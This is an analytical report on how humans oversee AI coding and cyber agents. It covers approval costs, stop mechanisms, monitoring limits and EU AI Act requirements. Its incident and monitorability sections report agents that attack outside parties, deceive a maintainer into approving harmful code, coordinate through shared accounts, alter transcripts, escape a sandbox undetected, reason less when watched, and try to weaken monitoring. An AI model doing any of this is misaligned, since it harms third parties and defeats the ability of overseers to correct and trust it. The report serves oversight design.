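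That is the safest choice when a task allows it, but many useful tasks need some dangerous access, and fixed rules cannot express every condition on how an agent uses it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that people write for Claude Code with the tool's built-in controls. An automated classification estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested that the true share was much lower. For example, the controls cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" because it depends on the content of a file, which permission rules do not inspect.

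Companies that sell automated checks also recommend fixed limits. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using the feature in isolated environments because its check would still allow some risky actions. OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests to start by adjusting the sandbox, not by teaching the reviewing agent to approve more. A sandbox can block access to most of the internet, while the check judges whether a particular upload to a permitted site contains private data.

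The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more modest case for auto mode in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*. He writes that it is not entirely safe but is much safer than skipping permission checks, and that people who clicked "yes" without thinking were not safe either. This strongly supports using an automated check for routine work, but does little to justify removing a careful human reviewer from the few actions that could do the most damage.

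Anthropic similarly advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Claude Code does not enforce this by default, so an organisation has to write ask rules for the commands involved. It should also choose a reviewer who knows the system and has time to inspect the change. Sending the request to whoever is using the agent could lower the catch rate from 89% to something closer to the testers' 13.6%. The automated check can still run on the same action if the organisation adds it as a separate step, so that a change goes ahead only when both the check and the reviewer approve it.

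## Measuring what oversight costs in useful work

Sending a production change to both an automated check and a careful reviewer is practical because such changes are rare. If every command went through the same process, the reviewer would have little time for anything else and the agent would spend much of the day idle. Asking a person is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents outweighs the work lost, so an organisation needs a realistic estimate of that lost work.

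### Four kinds of cost

Suppose an agent makes 40 approval requests a day. The reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, or 20 minutes in total. The reviewer is usually doing something else when a request arrives, so the agent waits three minutes for each answer and is idle for two hours a day. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, which blocks about one good action a day. The user never gives the agent overnight work, because it would stop at the first request and wait until morning.

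Often little is lost when an agent sits idle. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found only five that had to respond in real time. The other 15 could take minutes or longer, partly because people sometimes needed days to do the same work, and seven of them already included human review. Delays matter more for a voice assistant because callers won't wait three minutes for an answer.

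The reviewer's time is usually worth more, and reading requests takes up only part of it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 regular users of agents about what they do while an agent works. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and watching tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they intended. Users could not predict when the agent would finish, and an approval request that may appear at any moment presumably makes this worse. Outside coding, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that human interventions lasted only about 14 to 24 seconds, yet participants were neutral about whether the agent had saved them time.

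Wrongful refusals are hard to count because a log mixes them with correct ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that auto mode blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the check is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, 10% of sessions would include a wrongful block if each contained about 26 harmless actions. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were blocked wrongly.

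Some of the work lost to oversight leaves no record because nobody attempts it. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer used auto mode to start an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, one unanswered request at 10:15 would have stopped the work for the night. Nuro considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether, so the realistic alternative was not to do this work. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are. An organisation could estimate its own losses by recording which new kinds of task people delegate after it relaxes a limit.

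### How waiting adds up

If an agent works for an average of *w* minutes between requests and waits an average of *d* minutes for each answer, the share of time it is active is

*w* / (*w* + *d*)

An agent that works for 2 minutes between approval requests and waits 3 minutes for each answer is active 40% of the time. With the same wait, an agent that works for 18 minutes between requests is active 86% of the time. Cutting the wait to 30 seconds raises the first agent's active share to 80% and the second's to 97%. An organisation can therefore reduce idle time by having agents ask less often or reviewers answer faster, but once it has done one, the other matters much less.

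A few slow answers can account for most of the average wait. If a reviewer answers nine requests in one minute each and the tenth after 21 minutes because of a meeting, the average is three minutes. Answering the nine twice as fast would raise the first agent's active share from 40% to only 44%, while having a colleague answer the tenth within five minutes would raise it to 59%.

People's response times vary widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. The median gap before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten exceeded 20.6 minutes. Together, the gaps made up 92.3% of session time, or 64.3% with each gap capped at an hour.

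However, these are mostly pauses between tasks, when people read the results, decide what to do next or go home. For Codex, the researchers could also measure the delay around each tool call, which includes any wait for approval but not the tool's running time. It averaged 1.1 seconds, so approvals explain little of the idle time in these Codex sessions, perhaps because the developers had allowed most commands in advance. In a group like this, giving agents their next task promptly would keep them busier than removing approval steps would.

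An agent may also have useful work to do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that continue with the parts of a task that don't depend on the answer. For example, an agent handling a purchase can calculate each supplier's total cost while it waits for the manager to specify the latest acceptable delivery date. If the agent that waits three minutes could work during half of each wait, it would be active 70% of the time instead of 40%. An agent with other work to do can therefore benefit from asking early. Working during the wait helps less with approvals when all later steps depend on the action being approved, as they might with a change to a database.

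### Several agents, one reviewer

A person can run several agents so that some work while others wait. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once "fan-out". In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood relate this number to how long each robot stays active and how long the person must spend interacting with it.

The table below gives the fraction of time each agent is active when several agents share one reviewer. It assumes that the reviewer handles one request at a time and does nothing else, and that working and review times vary randomly around their averages.

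| Work between requests | Review time per request | 1 agent | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 40% | 17% | 8% |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 80% | 69% | 48% |
| 18 minutes | 3 minutes | 86% | 80% | 66% |
| 18 minutes | 30 seconds | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If an agent needs a three-minute review after every two minutes of work, it does 24 minutes of work an hour. Four agents sharing one reviewer do about 40 minutes in total, and so do eight. The reviewer can answer only 20 requests an hour, and each answer allows two minutes of work, so extra agents only lengthen the queue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, therefore treats the rule for when agents must ask for review and the number of reviewers as a single decision.

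Most people do not yet run that many agents. According to Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which uses a software vendor's own data, 84% of users run one or two at a time.

With more agents, the order in which people answer questions also matters. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent building a sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, while another asks whether shoppers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The best question to answer first depends on how much each answer delays the other tasks, so ranking the questions separately does not always work. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated these delays for each pair of tasks reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The simulation assumed that people always answer correctly, but real reviewers make mistakes.

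An automated check avoids most of the queue. One such system, described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), examines a command's effects in a sandbox. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, on top of the model's time to decide.

### Reported gains from auto mode

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If that meant going from 2 minutes to 18, with a three-minute wait at each interruption, the share of time the agent spends working would more than double. Anthropic reports a much smaller difference in output. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests.

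If people had been taking about 35 seconds to answer after every two minutes of work, and waiting were the only limit on output, a ninefold increase in the working time between stops would raise output by 25%. People may have answered that quickly, but other stages, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result, probably limit output too.

Auto mode may not have caused the 25% difference. Anthropic does not say whether it compared users with their own earlier output or with other people. If it compared them with others, the difference could have existed before they used auto mode. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference at one software company, where early adopters of AI tools had already been producing more pull requests than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. Teams may also choose auto mode for work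 that divides easily into many small changes. Anthropic could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which teams switch to auto mode.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more value. A pull request might fix a spelling mistake or add a major feature, and splitting one change into three triples the count. A faulty change also adds to the count when another pull request is needed to repair it. A company would learn more by measuring the total human time per finished feature, including review and repairs, and checking whether anyone uses the feature.

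### Where human review becomes the bottleneck

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

The researchers estimated AI's contribution by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

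Human reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

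The company handled the higher volume by letting more work bypass human reviewers, not by speeding up careful review. Among merged pull requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume grew. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss defects nobody has found yet. The study also covers finished code, not single commands.

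Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how AI coding tools affect software releases and use, as well as the amount of code written. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, they compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use did not.

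Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value below 1 means that plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. At that elasticity, if 1% more code would raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But human effort here includes design, coordination and preparing releases as well as review. The study supports the idea of a human bottleneck but does not show how much of it is review, so a company that removed its reviewers might still release software only slightly faster.

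Faster drafting with AI can lengthen the average wait in the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives a formula in which that wait depends on both the average job time and how much job times vary. Suppose a job takes exactly 30 minutes by hand. With AI it takes ten minutes to review, but one job in ten contains a missed error that takes two more hours to repair. The average job time falls to 22 minutes. If one job arrives each hour on average, at random times, the formula still gives a longer average wait, 23 minutes instead of 15, because the occasional repair delays every job behind it. At 1.8 jobs an hour, however, the manual team is close to overload, and AI shortens the average wait from 135 minutes to 79.

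### How inconvenience undoes oversight

In the same model, a busy reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

Users of coding agents can also switch off approval requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share allowing any shell command at 5%, while another 43% had a rule nearly as broad, such as allowing every Python command.

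In addition, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. The 62% combines very different choices, since turning off prompts for a harmless test command may be sensible. Some of the sessions without checks probably ran in isolated environments. The figures show how widely people reduced approvals, but not how much risk they took. A broad rule can also outlast the task it was created for. Someone who allows all Python commands to finish a tedious job on Friday may forget the rule by Monday, when the agent is working on something more dangerous.

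A stricter approval rule can therefore stop less harm. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions they see. If every action needs approval and a quarter of sessions bypass the approval step, reviewers stop 45% of all harmful actions. If approval is needed only for a risky group containing 90% of the harmful actions, and 5% of sessions bypass it, reviewers stop 51%. These figures assume that harm is spread evenly across sessions, and a company would have to measure its own rates. Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro was building a tool on this principle, which automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

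### Competitive pressure

Companies have a similar incentive to cut review when they think their rivals are moving faster. He and colleagues note that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. Neither example shows a company removing reviewers, but the target at the company they studied shows how pressure to use AI could lead to less review. That company counted merged pull requests, so a careful review that delayed a merge lowered the month's count, and preventing a defect did not raise it.

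The main counterargument is that failures cost money. In one session at Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and deleting training jobs using hundreds of specialised chips. Suppose removing a reviewer saves a company $100,000 a year and a serious accident costs $500,000. The saving disappears if the change causes one extra accident every five years. In any one year, though, about four in five companies that took this risk would have no extra accident and would look more efficient than their cautious competitors.

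All three companies in Vorwerck's article kept some stricter limits after adopting auto mode. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when working on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers to promote its product, but their choices suggest that companies will pay for oversight that takes less work, as well as for speed.

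A company has less reason to prevent accidents when others bear the loss. If an agent exposes customers' records, the customers suffer much of the harm. A company that expected to pay only a tenth of the $500,000 would break even at two extra accidents a year instead of one every five years.

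## Keeping control when approval comes too late or is manipulated

An organisation can avoid waiting for approval by letting an agent act at once while a person watches and can stop it. The safety of this arrangement, called "human on the loop", depends on how much harm the agent can do before the person intervenes. A very capable agent might also hide its actions from the person watching, or persuade a reviewer to approve something harmful.

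### Noticing, understanding and acting

A watcher has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and then stop the agent. If the agent causes harm at a steady rate *r*, the harm done by the time it stops is

*r* × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting forty files, at one file per second.

| What the watcher has | Notice | Understand | Act | Files lost |
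|---|---|---|---|---|
| A log that scrolls past | 15 s | 12 s | 8 s | 35 |
| An alert when deletions begin | 3 s | 12 s | 8 s | 23 |
| The alert and a stop button | 3 s | 12 s | 1 s | 16 |

The alert saves more files than the button because noticing was the slowest stage. But at ten files a second, the agent would delete all forty in four seconds, before even the best-equipped watcher could stop it. Software that paused the agent after five deletions would limit the loss to five at either speed. This pause acts as an approval step that starts with the sixth file.

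The formula applies only to harm that builds up. If an agent transfers a company's whole bank balance in one payment, the harm is complete after the first action, and watching helps only if the bank can recall the money. One advantage of watching over prior approval is that the watcher sees results. A batch of refunds may look fine when it is proposed but obviously wrong once customers start to complain.

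### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

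| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to respond |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer left |

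The car travelled roughly 350 feet between detecting the pedestrian and hitting her at 39 mph. The operator was looking away for most of that time and started to steer about a second after she looked up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience.

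The investigators also criticised how Uber had set up the monitoring. They called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of vigilance in people who watch a machine that usually works. Uber had done little to counter it. The company filmed the operators but rarely checked whether they followed its procedures. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars, which left one person with more to do and no colleague to notice a lapse.

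Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Its own software would not brake hard if it could only soften a crash, not avoid it. The operator was therefore the only safeguard in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, after the software had been driving for 19 minutes. Uber later restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept the factory braking available.

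One crash cannot show how often human monitors fail, and someone supervising a software agent may have minutes to react where a driver has seconds. But the driver's task was easier in that she could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen, whereas someone supervising an agent usually has to infer it from a log. An organisation that relies on a human monitor can copy two of Uber's later changes by checking that the monitor is paying attention and keeping an automatic limit that works when they are not.

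### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent.

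In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It used deception to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI stresses that these configurations are not sold to the public and that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

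Later work suggests that more than one model behaves this way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model made similar attempts, and did so more often than its predecessors. Those tests simulated every action, so no real person was involved.

The agents' unsanctioned behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within an hour, staff had worked out what was happening, ended every run and isolated the machines. A faster way to stop the agents would therefore have saved less than an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and such monitoring might have detected the behaviour up to three days earlier.

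OpenAI has described a similar gap in its July incident, when models under test broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitoring it deployed after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

AISI reports that some of the attempts came close to succeeding and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. The maintainer's refusal is still good evidence that a person can stop a harmful action by an advanced agent that is actively trying to deceive them. But this maintainer had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew the project, gained nothing from the agent's success, and were judging a stranger's code, which people have reason to distrust.

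A single refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse, and an agent can also try other projects. If each maintainer independently had a 90% chance of refusing, an agent that approached ten projects would have a 65% chance of getting its code accepted by at least one.

### More agents than anyone can watch

A person who checks 30 agents in turn, spending 20 seconds on each, gets back to the first one after ten minutes. If an agent goes wrong at a random moment, it will run for five minutes on average before the person checks it again. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 60 actions in that time, or 120 if the person had twice as many agents to check.

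An automated monitor can check every action, but people still have to deal with its alerts. Suppose 100 agents each take 150 actions an hour, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's automated check in March. The monitor would produce 60 false alarms an hour. If each took a minute to review, they would keep one person busy full time, even if no real problem arose. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the load but let more harmful actions through.

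*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that automated monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents used internally at the companies that build the most advanced models, and that these companies often build the monitors from their own models. People then supervise the monitor more than the agents. The post proposes that independent evaluators work inside each developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside its authority, and can be trusted. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has an interest in the idea because it has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

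Watching each agent separately can also miss what several agents do together. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left behind, including accounts. A reviewer who had seen only one of the later runs might not have known where the accounts came from. Someone therefore needs to watch the channels agents can use to reach each other, such as shared files, as well as the agents themselves.

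The same limit applies to reviewing the logs afterwards. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its July incident. Henry reports that their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts. One person working eight hours a day for those six days would have had just over two minutes per transcript.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones. Logs are more useful as evidence if the software stores them where the agent has no write access.

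### What a usable stop needs

A message telling an agent to stop relies on the agent to comply, and the agent may misread it or continue the task another way. A dependable stop works from outside the model by ending the process and cutting its network connection. After its incident, AISI applied this principle more generally in its testing, holding that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

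Ending an agent's process is often not enough, because the agent may have scheduled a job for midnight, copied a password or opened an account elsewhere. These remain after the agent stops, as the reuse of accounts in the July incident shows. Whoever stops an agent should be able to cancel all its access from one place. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes help if that person misses one, provided the agent can't renew them. Accounts the agent created on outside services are harder to deal with, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

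The system also needs a safe state to return to. Switching off a car's driving software at 45 mph does not make the car safe, and stopping an agent halfway through a database change may leave half the customers with new prices and half with old ones. Many databases prevent this by treating a group of changes as a single unit, which either completes or has no effect. For other work, the agent can save a checkpoint before each risky stage, and the owner can practise restoring it. A watcher who has never tried stopping the agent may hesitate to do so for fear of making things worse.

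That fear is a reason to offer a pause as well as a full stop. Suppose a watcher needs ten minutes to investigate something odd. Pausing the agent for that long would cost $100 in lost work, while a real problem would cost $1,000 a minute. Letting the agent run therefore risks $10,000, so pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 1%, which is long before the watcher is fairly sure there is one.

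Sometimes the right decision is to stop a whole activity. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing about two months later. By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Watching more capable systems

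All these measures assume that a person or monitor can recognise a harmful action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

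In one test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

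The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, about 16% ended in an unnoticed escape. If earlier models refused less often, the overall rate may have risen much less than the comparison suggests. But refusals don't offer much reassurance if the concern is a system that has decided to escape. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox that left only those routes open could make monitoring more effective.

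Monitors that read a model's written reasoning could have less to read if the model can plan without writing anything down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI also found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

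Tests of behaviour are also becoming harder to interpret. In 96% of the runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a system behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it may behave differently in ordinary work. AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

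The monitor in the sandbox test was automated, so the 45% is not a human error rate. But a person approving actions usually has the same kind of evidence and less time to study it, and nothing in these results suggests that people would do better.

### Persuading the reviewer

An agent that cannot hide an action might try to talk a reviewer into allowing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive AI models are. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader.

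Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even after this, the AI shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with just under 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

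The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

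The effect mostly faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 when researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later. That fading matters for elections but does little to protect an approval step, because a reviewer needs to stay persuaded only long enough to click "approve".

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with harmful aims could persuade the people who audit them, but they did not test this. Their participants were volunteers who discussed political questions for a median of 14 minutes and had no duty to resist persuasion. A reviewer has a defined job and can often check the facts, such as who owns a file. But newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested, and a reviewer partway through a long queue may be less careful than someone who has agreed to a conversation.

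The findings support strict limits on what an agent can write to its reviewer. Capping the length and speed of its messages would help, but an AI restricted this way was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. It is safer to give the agent no chance to argue and have other software supply the evidence. A reviewer who needs an explanation can ask a colleague who has not been talking to the agent.

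Even an agent that is not trying to deceive anyone can mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. A reviewer who relied on the agent's stated reasons would have read an apparently sincere explanation of why the action was harmless.

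### Approval and severe loss of control

Severe active loss of control, in which a system works against human command, is the hardest case for human approval. Approval can prevent it only if harmful actions must go through approval and the reviewer can understand them and cannot be misled. Critics can point to evidence against each condition.

Agents have already acted outside the channels that people meant to control. OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment, and AISI's agents used an internet connection meant for downloading tools. Agents are also becoming harder to understand as they take on longer tasks and write down less of their reasoning. Reviewers may also be misled, since AI models now argue better than expert humans, and at least one has tried to deceive a real person into approving harmful code.

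If each of the three conditions held for 80% of harmful actions, and the failures were independent, all three would hold for only 51%. A system that resists oversight could make this worse by choosing actions for which at least one condition fails. Suppose 95% of the ways to cause some harm require approval. An agent that happens on one of these ways at random will meet the approval step 95% of the time, but an agent trying to avoid approval may choose from the other 5%. Catch rates measured on careless mistakes would then greatly overstate the protection against deliberate evasion.

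An AI system can resist in this way without seeking power. AISI concluded that its agents did so to complete the task they had been set. More capable agents will find more ways around a reviewer.

Defenders of approval can accept all this and reply that no safeguard has to work alone. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight techniques as layered defences and finds that existing ones largely work well for today's systems. If three independent layers each missed 20% of harmful actions, only 0.8% would get past all three. In the July incident, several layers were absent or failed, but the need for the maintainer's approval still blocked the worst outcome.

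This reply is weaker if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose that in 5% of cases, a single cause defeats all three, for example because the system has altered the log on which they all rely. If each layer still misses 20% overall, the three together will miss about 5.4%, nearly seven times the 0.8% they would miss if they failed independently. A reviewer who reads a summary from the same monitor that passed the action adds much less protection than one who checks the file system.

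The layers may also weaken together as models improve. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for AISI and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. The experts disagreed about whether watching and blocking a system's actions will be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers will need stronger evidence before deployment that the system itself is safe, which they can't get from any arrangement of reviewers.

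An approval step can still be valuable against a resisting system if it covers the actions that would let the system escape other controls, such as obtaining new credentials, opening a network connection, changing a log or switching off a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's own agents have tried to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Requests for such actions should be rare, and a reviewer can understand "turn off monitoring for this server" without following the rest of the agent's work. If the surrounding software blocks these actions until two people approve them, an agent has to ask openly or attempt a break-in, which gives the monitors another chance to catch it.

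## Checking the arrangement against legal requirements

The EU's AI Act will soon prohibit anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For other uses, the Act requires effective human oversight but leaves organisations to work out how to provide it.

### What Article 14 requires

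Article 14 of the Act sets out the oversight rules and applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit decisions and education, and AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that edits a company's website would not normally count as high-risk, but the same model would if the company used it to filter job applications.

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds in a non-binding summary that oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the organisation that uses it.

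As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. In any particular case, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

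Of these requirements, only the biometric rule requires approval before each action. For the others, it may be enough to have someone who watches the system and can reverse its decisions, but high-risk decisions that nobody can reverse probably need an approval step.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement, because people can know about a bias and still have it. But the article also requires oversight to be effective. Although a developer might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, a warning that doesn't change reviewers' decisions is little evidence of effective oversight.

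Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A supplier could therefore meet its obligations while its customer does not, for instance because the customer gives the job to a trainee who cannot overrule a manager.

*Article 14* lifts the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or deportation. According to the Act's recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

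### Postponed dates and draft guidance

Most high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and the National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
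- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date have a grace period and may escape the rules until their design changes significantly.

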